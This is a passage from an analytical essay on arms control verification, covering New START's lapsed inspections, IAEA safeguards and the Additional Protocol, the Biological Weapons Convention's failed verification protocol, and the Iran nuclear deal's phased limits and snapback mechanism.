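The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile. The State Department had reported every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. INF inspections had stopped in 2001, but they had covered declared sites, so inspectors might not have found the new missile anyway. American intelligence found it without them. In the deterrence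 inequality, the probability of detection was high enough, but the penalty of five years of accusations was too small.

New START lost its monitoring in stages. Both governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, citing American support for Ukraine, and that November it postponed talks in Cairo on resuming them, UPI (2022) reported. When Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, it also stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind.

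The United States then had to judge Russian compliance from outside the country. It concluded that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The finding shows that national technical means can do more than count silos, but it is too vague to support a charge of cheating. Inspections could have reduced the uncertainty.

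New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump wanted a new treaty, and his officials wanted it to address China's weapons too. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*).

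Each side now depends mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence. These still work well for monitoring silos, submarines and bombers, but according to the European Leadership Network's commentary, estimates of deployed warheads are becoming less accurate without inspections. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means has also lapsed. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could at most double the warheads on its land-based missiles, from 400 to 800, and that Russia could add about 400 to its own. Either increase would take time, and much of the work would be hard to see from space.

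The Federation considers it implausible that inspectors will return soon. One of its analysts and Igor Morić of Princeton have proposed "cooperative technical means", in which states would use their own or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track their bombers. States also counted launchers under SALT I in 1972, and they would again largely have to estimate the number of warheads inside.

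## Nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear safeguards became stronger without any change to the text of the treaty that requires them, whereas Washington and Moscow gained inspection rights by signing new treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members never to acquire such weapons. Those members must also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to bombs. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had accepted safeguards, had a large secret weapons programme, partly housed in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA and its members spent the next six years changing the system, and in 1997 they added a new legal instrument, the Additional Protocol.

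### Counting declared material

When the treaty took effect in 1970, nobody had worked out how its safeguards would operate. An IAEA committee negotiated a model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each state signs its own version with the IAEA. The model gives the IAEA a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, but the procedures in its second half are much narrower and deal almost entirely with material the state has declared.

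Safeguards aim to detect, in time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It is a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

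Inspectors rely mainly on accounting. If a plant begins a period with a stock B, receives R, ships out S and measures a stock of E at the end, the material unaccounted for is

MUF = B + R − S − E.

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700, ships 780 and then measures 15. It should have 20, so 5 kilograms are missing on paper. But if it can measure the 800 kilograms it handled only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is about 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity, and the missing 5 may be measurement error. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

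On routine visits, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed in advance. They may spend at most a sixth of a person-year on each reactor annually. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes INFCIRC/153 as a compromise between governments that disagreed about how intrusive inspectors should be.

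The IAEA did have one stronger power, the special inspection. It could request one at other places if it considered a state's information inadequate, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, could demand one in urgent cases. Officials came to regard special inspections as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. Before 1993 the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, where a new government had asked for help clarifying what its predecessor had done. In 1989 an IAEA paper still described inspections as aiming mainly to confirm, on time, that a facility's records were correct.

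Within these limits, safeguards worked well. Rosenthal and colleagues found no significant diversion of declared material under the treaty. The probability of detection in the deterrence inequality was high for a state that took plutonium from a declared plant but close to zero for one that built a secret plant, so any government that wanted a bomb would have chosen to build in secret.

### What Iraq hid

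Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Inspectors had no routine access to the rest of the site. Iraq had used those areas to separate plutonium from uranium it had secretly irradiated, and to test electromagnetic isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with large magnets. Elsewhere in the country, it had built or was building two production plants for the magnetic method, a centrifuge plant and a nuclear weapons factory.

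Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the agreement did not require it to report much of the supporting work. Most safeguards procedures applied only once uranium was pure enough for fuel or enrichment, so Iraq did not have to report the more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that it produced at home. The agreement also did not cover workshops that made magnets or centrifuge parts, because they handled no nuclear material. A state had to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, and several of Iraq's largest plants had not reached that point.

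In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, some foreign governments tracked and intercepted purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme, but none gave the IAEA evidence about particular sites. At least one government already suspected Al Tarmiya, one of the magnetic-separation plants. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on that suspicion alone, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

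Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq had lost the war and the UN Security Council had given them powers far beyond those in INFCIRC/153. Even then they depended heavily on foreign intelligence, which led one team to a large store of documents about the programme.

### Changes under the existing agreements

The IAEA began with measures it believed the existing agreements allowed. In 1992 the Board called on states to report a new plant when they decided to build it, and in 1993 it set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment. The IAEA also became much more willing to use satellite images and intelligence from member states.

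The most important new technique was environmental sampling, which the IAEA first used in Iraq. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles of dust. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with a much higher share is evidence of enrichment nearby. Analysts can also date the chemical separation of plutonium by measuring how much americium it contains. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays into it at about 5 percent a year.

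North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples from its reprocessing plant indicated several. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised structures that appeared to hold the reprocessing waste. When the IAEA presented these images, its Board was "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues, because the organisation had previously been averse to outside information. North Korea refused access to the two sites. In 1993 the Board demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused that too and threatened to leave the treaty, and the Security Council could not make it comply. Monitoring had improved enough to expose a false declaration under an old-style agreement, but the penalty was still too small.

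After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it let inspectors visit any place they considered necessary and take samples. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. Their questions contributed to the government's decision in 1993 to disclose that it had built and dismantled six bombs. In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board accepted sampling at any place that inspectors already had the right to enter.

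### What the protocol added

Negotiators wrote the Additional Protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it that May. It requires states to make a much wider declaration, covering activities from uranium mines to nuclear waste and including the manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017). It also gives inspectors the right, called complementary access, to visit places beyond the strategic points to check for undeclared activity or settle a question. Most of the new rules address a weakness that Iraq had exploited.

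| Gap in Iraq | Rule before 1991 | Rule after the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Secret work beside declared facilities | Routine access only to strategic points | Access to any building on a nuclear site, at two hours' notice if inspectors are already there |
| Home-produced uranium concentrate | No duty to report production | State declares its mines and concentration plants |
| Workshops for enrichment equipment | No duty to report work without nuclear material | State declares the manufacture of listed equipment |
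| Imported equipment | No duty to report trade | Exporting state reports listed items |
| Plants under construction | Notice 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Notice when the state decides to build (the 1992 change) |

The Additional Protocol would have made Tuwaitha a very risky place to hide anything, because inspectors could have walked into the next building and wiped a surface for samples. It would have helped less at Al Tarmiya. The IAEA can ask to visit places away from nuclear sites, normally at 24 hours' notice, but it needs a reason to ask about a particular place. States can also shield sensitive equipment during a visit, and the lists of equipment omit items that have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The IAEA once proposed reporting and verifying imports as well as exports, but the final text has no systematic verification of either.

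### Why states had to sign something new

In 1995 the IAEA's members considered whether it needed new legal authority. One view was that if the IAEA had a duty to verify that a state had declared everything, the existing agreements must also give it the means. Spain suggested that members adopt a declaration interpreting the agreements that way. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading, and the European Union wanted each state to accept the new measures explicitly. In a second volume of the *Review*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) report the secretariat's reply that every safeguards agreement had two parties, so the IAEA could not reinterpret it alone. States could volunteer extra access, but they could also withdraw it.

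Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been harder than adopting the Additional Protocol. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time. The protocol avoided these vetoes. It probably didn't reduce coverage much, because the protocol is voluntary and an amendment would also have bound only the states that ratified it.

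The Additional Protocol's larger drawback was that putting the new access rights in an optional document made it much harder to argue that the IAEA already had them. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the protocol's existence suggests "politically, if not also legally" that the IAEA cannot apply its measures in states that have not accepted it. Germany had suggested an alternative in 1995, arguing that the right of special inspection was already an effective tool for serious cases and that the IAEA needed a new "safeguards culture". North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993 suggests that this would not have been enough.

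The protocol also needed concessions from the five nuclear-weapon states, although it was not mainly meant to check them. Countries without nuclear weapons, including Germany and Japan, were reluctant to accept more inspection than the five did. All five agreed to accept at least some of the measures. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those that could help detect activity in countries without nuclear weapons. Without these commitments, the Board could not have reached consensus.

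### Who has accepted it

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them, about three-quarters, also had a protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The Board had approved the protocol's text 28 years earlier. The 47 states without one include some with important nuclear programmes. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had not signed. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also have no protocol.

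If a state has a protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities there, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The United Arab Emirates has received this conclusion four years running (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*). At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and a protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The IAEA was still looking into possible undeclared activity in 61 states, according to a summary of its 2024 findings carried by Energy Jobline (2025), so only about 75 had the broader conclusion. For another 31 states, which had no protocol, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use.

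Old terms can survive even when almost everyone considers them inadequate. States with very little nuclear material may sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspends most safeguards procedures. The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that the original text suspended too much, because it removed even the duty to send an initial report. Twenty years later, 13 states still used the original text, and the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them.

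Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol in the year to June 2025, but it has not accepted the Additional Protocol. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that does not require it to accept one. According to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that other measures in preparation would come close to the Additional Protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the deal would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Fast access to declared sites would not have exposed Iraq's production plants.

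### How strong a ratchet

This case is good evidence that a weakly monitored agreement can acquire better monitoring without new limits. The broad duty in INFCIRC/153 helped a great deal because it already covered undeclared material, so negotiators in the 1990s could argue about methods instead of asking states to give up anything new. The IAEA also had inspectors and a Board that could discuss the problem at almost every meeting from 1991 to 1996. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither when defectors exposed the Soviet programme.

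Nothing in the safeguards system made improvement automatic. The same gaps had existed for about twenty years, and inspectors learned how serious they were only because Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. If Iraq had not invaded in 1990, its nuclear programme would probably have stayed hidden for longer. The timing was also unusually favourable for reform. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Iraq's defeat left it unable to influence the discussions, and that South Africa, China and France had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and 1992.

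The adoption figures probably overstate the gain in security, because a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse the protocol. But refusal is only weak evidence of bad intentions, since some states have objected on principle. Egypt argued during the negotiations that safeguards should apply universally, and Brazil objected to letting the nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept.

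Verification has improved somewhat even in states that refuse the protocol. The IAEA can buy satellite images of any country and take samples wherever its inspectors already have access. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These methods can give the IAEA grounds to suspect a hidden plant, but in a state without the protocol it would still have to request a special inspection to get inside.

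## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of weapons made from germs or toxins (poisons that living things produce). It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, and 189 states have joined it. Nuclear safeguards improved partly because the IAEA already had inspectors, but the convention has never had inspectors. Governments have discussed adding verification since 1991 but have not adopted any. Of the agreements discussed so far, the convention provides the strongest evidence for lock-in.

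### A ban on weapons that seemed useless

In the 1960s diplomats in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies relied on them much less. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread back to the attacker's own side. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and backed the British proposal. Signing the convention therefore did not require the United States to give up anything more.

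Officials also doubted that inspections could work. A vaccine plant can make germ weapons with much the same equipment it uses for vaccines, and a dangerous stock could fit in a small building. Britain's first draft provided for UN investigations when a state alleged a germ attack against it. The Soviet Union, which then refused to admit foreign arms inspectors, agreed to a separate biological treaty in 1971, and the final text left out those investigations.

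This put the probability of detection in the deterrence inequality close to zero, so a party would comply only if it saw nothing to gain from cheating. The United States had concluded that it had nothing to gain, but it had little evidence that the Soviet Union had reached the same conclusion about itself.

### The right to complain

The convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this wording covers germs nobody has discovered yet. But it also makes the ban depend on purpose, such as whether a flask of anthrax is meant for vaccines or weapons, which is hard for an inspector to observe.

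A party that suspects another of violating the convention can ask for consultations under Article V, or it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so neither article would have helped against the Soviet Union. Russia brought the first complaint under Article VI in 2022, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

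### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also developed vaccines and drugs.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and asked for an explanation in 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Article V of the convention gave the United States no right to visit the site.

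People inside the Soviet biological weapons programme revealed its existence to the West. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. American scientists allowed into the city interviewed families and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on the same day.

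Inspectors might well have missed the Soviet weapons program at Biopreparat, because the organization also did real civilian work that it could show them. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would have been more useful. In 1992, investigators used interviews and medical records to discredit the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and they could have done so in 1979 if they had been allowed in. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

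The convention also failed to reassure Moscow. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

### Voluntary declarations

The parties first tried to strengthen the convention in 1986, when they agreed to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and related matters. They later added biological defence programmes, past weapons work and vaccine plants. Nobody checks these declarations, and those the Soviet Union submitted in the late 1980s did not mention its weapons programme.

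For more than thirty years, no more than half of the parties submitted a declaration in any one year. Participation has since improved, and 117 states had submitted one in 2025 by December, the sixth annual record in a row, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025). That is still only about 62 percent of the parties. The forms have not changed since 2011, a United Nations official noted in a 2025 briefing.

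*BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the convention's declarations have had no meaningful effect on confidence in compliance, because participation was low, submissions may be incomplete or inaccurate, and few people analyse the data. The convention has no organisation that could analyse it. Its support unit, created in 2006, has four staff members and mainly runs meetings and collects the declarations, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

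### Twenty-one possible measures

The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's biological weapons as well as its nuclear programme. That September the parties set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification "from a scientific and technical standpoint". It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. These included off-site measures, such as satellite surveillance and searches of scientific publications, and on-site measures, such as interviews, sampling, audits and permanent monitoring.

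The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded that no single measure could reliably separate banned from permitted work, but that some combinations could do better. For example, suppose a country has 1,000 peaceful laboratories and one secret weapons plant. A measure that has a 90 percent chance of flagging the plant, but also flags 5 percent of the laboratories, would flag about 50 innocent sites. If inspectors pursued only the sites that a second, independent measure of the same quality also flagged, they would suspect two or three innocent sites and still have an 81 percent chance of flagging the plant. Real measures would not be fully independent, because a good cover story could defeat several of them at once.

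VEREX also considered whether inspectors would learn commercial secrets. The Netherlands and Canada had held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised confidential information. These results were encouraging, but two trials at cooperative sites could not show how well inspections would work when a government was hiding something.

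### The protocol that failed

In 1994 the parties created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. According to The Trench, a website on biological and chemical disarmament, negotiators meant to model the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That treaty sends international inspectors to chemical plants. An early text from the group would have required annual declarations, including of biological defence programmes, and later drafts added visits and investigations.

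The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. By the end, its draft still had more than a thousand disputed passages, marked by square brackets (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime*). The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, therefore wrote a compromise text.

The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information (International Information Programs, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The US government said it could not support the text even with changes, and the talks collapsed.

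Pearson, Dando and Sims, who supported the protocol, called the US decision to reject it a "huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, had told Congress two weeks earlier that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear imperfections (International Information Programs, 2001).

The talks might have failed anyway. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and four other states had asked to return to the old draft with all its disputed passages. Some developing countries also wanted the protocol to restrict Western export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments would not accept. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the negotiations, judge that the negotiators were still some way from an effective system when the talks collapsed. They also judge that other major powers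 shared some of the United States' concerns.

### The working group since 2022

For the next 21 years the parties did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including "possible legally-binding measures". The group covers seven subjects, from verification to scientific cooperation, and can adopt its report only by consensus.

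The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but its December session closed without a final report, according to CBW Events. A few days later, the parties' annual meeting could not agree on its rules of procedure, according to its *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. This agreement was provisional, and no state would be bound by the agreed passages if the whole report failed. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also held out on several points. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls, which were also disputed in 2001, among the remaining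 disagreements.

On verification, the draft mainly proposes that the parties set up another working group at their 2027 review conference. Delegates agreed that the group should exist but not on what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit it to the bans on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them, while others wanted it to cover more of the convention, including the promise of scientific cooperation. Delegates also disagreed about whether to mention legally binding measures.

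Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process risked "imploding" without an agreement. The last session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them artificial intelligence could greatly increase the threat from biological weapons.

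### Is it lock-in?

The convention may still lack strong verification because biological weapons are too hard to verify, although its history also looks like lock-in. Inspectors cannot track quantities of germs as they track quantities of plutonium, because germs multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies about a millionfold in ten hours, so with enough nutrients a missing milligram could become a kilogram in a day. Even if inspectors found nothing missing, that would be weak evidence of compliance.

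Experience in Iraq suggests that verification is difficult but not hopeless. After 1991, UN inspectors had far more access there than any proposed protocol would have given them, yet Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995. The inspectors obtained the admission partly by tracing imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq had imported far more of these than its hospitals needed.

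Verification tools have improved since then, and investigators can now use online trade records, much sharper commercial satellite images and genetic methods for tracing germs. Technical progress also helps cheaters, because new plants can switch quickly from one product to another. Revill and colleagues note that the parties have not systematically assessed verification technology together since VEREX. Governments would presumably have done so as the tools changed if technical difficulty were the only obstacle.

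Industry and defence interests also blocked change. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal their secrets. Chemical companies had accepted inspections, which one former UN inspector attributes partly to "historical guilt" over their role in chemical weapons. The US government also had secrets. In September 2001, American newspapers revealed that it had built a small plant capable of producing germs, to see how easily terrorists could do it. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for Russian and Iranian objections in 2026, though those governments may have military reasons.

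Mahley complained that the protocol was both too weak and too intrusive, and no deal is possible under those conditions in Coe and Vaynman's model. If those conditions held in 1972 and 2001, inspections would have been impossible both times, whatever the first treaty had said.

The 1972 convention is a case of lock-in only if it made later inspections harder to get. Holding out for inspections in 1972 would almost certainly have produced no treaty, because Moscow would not have accepted them. The better argument for lock-in concerns the late 1980s, when Moscow began to accept inspectors. If biological weapons had still been part of the chemical negotiations, they might have come under the inspections agreed in 1993. By then, governments that wanted biological inspections could no longer offer a ban in return, because the ban already existed. But including biological weapons might have delayed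 or prevented the chemical treaty.

The consensus rule also made it easy for one government to stop reform. But the rule cannot fully explain why reform failed, since the protocol's supporters could have adopted a version among themselves, much as willing states accepted the Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards. They did not try, perhaps because a protocol without the United States would have left out the largest biotechnology industry.

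Governments could gather better evidence on why the convention still lacks inspections. They could hide mock weapons programmes in working vaccine plants and send in inspectors who did not know where to look, under the rules of a proposed protocol. If the inspectors usually failed, technical difficulty would be the best explanation. If they succeeded without exposing secrets and governments still refused inspections, the cause would more likely be political. A new treaty on a subject equally hard to verify would then help to distinguish the lasting effect of leaving inspections out of the original convention from opposition by industry and the military. If governments accepted inspectors under the new treaty but still refused them under the convention, the original omission would probably be to blame.

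For now, technical difficulty and the interests of industry and defence seem enough to explain the failure in 2001. The omission of verification in 1972 better explains why so little happened afterwards, because it left the convention without a permanent body like the one that pushed for reform at the IAEA.

### Worth having anyway

Mahley himself insisted in 2001 that the lack of a protocol did not release any party from the ban (International Information Programs, 2001). Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says the convention played a major part in an "underlying success", which is that biological weapons never became as widespread as many had feared. Guterres made a similar claim in December 2026.

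It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the convention caused. If biological weapons are as impractical as Nixon's advisers thought, most governments would have avoided them anyway. The Soviet programme, probably the largest in history, grew while the ban was in force. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, built biological weapons in the 1980s.

But both governments hid what they were doing, which suggests that they expected exposure to harm them. Secrecy also made it harder to train troops with the weapons or threaten enemies with them. When Yeltsin ended the Soviet programme in 1992, at least officially, he could present this as keeping an existing promise, and other governments could hold Russia to that promise without negotiating a new ban. Without the convention, there would probably have been no biological treaty for another twenty years, and it is hard to see how that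 would have restrained the Soviet Union more. There is therefore a good case for signing the convention, but the Soviet programme shows that it gave little protection against a government that wanted the weapons.

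## The Iran nuclear deal's phases and sunset clauses

The Iran nuclear deal had close monitoring from the start and limits that ended on set dates, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention combined a permanent ban with almost no monitoring. In the deal, formally titled the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators set the whole timetable in advance, and most of its later steps loosened the limits. The deal broke down before most of those steps fell due.

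### Limits with end dates

The main limits were on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7 percent. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. The deal allowed Iran to enrich only to 3.67 percent, at one plant in Natanz, with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.

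The table applies the deal's durations to the actual dates of its first two milestones, which come from Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

| Planned date | Milestone | What was due to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2015 | Adoption Day | The deal takes effect and both sides prepare |
| 16 January 2016 | Implementation Day | The IAEA confirms Iran's first cuts, and the main nuclear sanctions end or lapse |
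| 18 October 2023 | Transition Day (8 years) | More sanctions end, and Iran seeks to ratify the Additional Protocol |
| January 2024 | Year 8 of the limits | Iran starts making advanced centrifuges, without their rotors |
| 18 October 2025 | Termination Day (10 years) | The UN resolution behind the deal expires |
| January 2026 | Year 10 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges ends |
| January 2031 | Year 15 | The caps on enrichment level and stockpile end, as do the bans on enriching at Fordow, an underground plant, and on extracting plutonium |
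| January 2036 | Year 20 | Monitoring of centrifuge rotors and bellows ends |
| January 2041 | Year 25 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends |

The monitoring of centrifuge parts and ore was meant to outlast the limits because it addressed a different danger, a secret enrichment plant. Such a plant needs centrifuges and uranium. If inspectors can account for every rotor and every drum of ore concentrate, a government will find it hard to supply one, however much it is legally allowed to enrich elsewhere.

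### What each side gave and when

The deal's *Annex V* required Iran to act first. Iran put thousands of centrifuges into storage, reduced its uranium stockpile and disabled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Sanctions relief followed on the day the IAEA verified these steps. The EU ended its main economic sanctions and the UN ended its earlier resolutions, while the United States only stopped applying its sanctions laws, mostly through presidential waivers.

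Iran's main concession on monitoring was just as provisional. From Implementation Day, it applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, without ratifying it. Iran had done the same from December 2003 to February 2006, then stopped.

The two sides planned to make these commitments firmer on Transition Day. Iran's government would seek ratification from its parliament, and the US government would ask Congress to repeal the sanctions laws. Both promised only to "seek" these results because neither controlled its legislature. So for the first eight years, each side could withdraw its most important concession fairly easily.

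Transition Day would come after eight years even if the IAEA had not reached its broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. It could come earlier if the IAEA reached that conclusion sooner.

### A veto turned around

Lifting UN sanctions required a Security Council resolution, and if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore them. The negotiators therefore included an unusual clause, which Galbraith (2021) calls a "trigger termination", that let a single participant start a process for ending the sanctions relief.

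The process, usually known as snapback, began with a complaint to a Joint Commission of the deal's participants, which had 15 days to resolve it. The complaint then went to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board for another 15 days, after which the commission had five more days to settle the matter. A participant that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".

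*Resolution 2231 (2015)* then gave the UN Security Council 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* sanctions relief. If the Council did not adopt one, six older resolutions on Iran applied again automatically. A Russian or Chinese veto could not help Iran, because it would only defeat the resolution that kept the sanctions off. Britain, France and the United States could each veto that resolution, so any one of them could restore the sanctions alone, about 65 days after first complaining.

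The snapback of sanctions addressed a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation. In the deterrence inequality, it made the penalty L much more certain. But it was a poor penalty for small violations, because Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. A government that used the snapback therefore risked losing both the limits on Iran's nuclear program and the inspectors.

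The snapback also expired too soon. It was due to end with Resolution 2231 in October 2025, more than five years before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile. If Iran had broken those caps in the years between, governments could still have imposed national sanctions, but restoring UN sanctions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. By then Iran would also have received nearly all the relief that the deal promised.

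### How long a bomb's worth of uranium takes

US officials explained the value of the limits by estimating breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it openly abandoned the limits. They put it at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Breakout time does not include building the bomb itself, which takes longer.

A rough calculation gives similar results. One bomb's worth is the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns an amount F of feed into P of product and W of waste, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each, the work is

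P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

Making a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting from 3.67 percent uranium, which is reactor grade, takes only about 52 units if the waste contains about the same share of uranium-235 as natural uranium. Nearly three-quarters of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches reactor grade.

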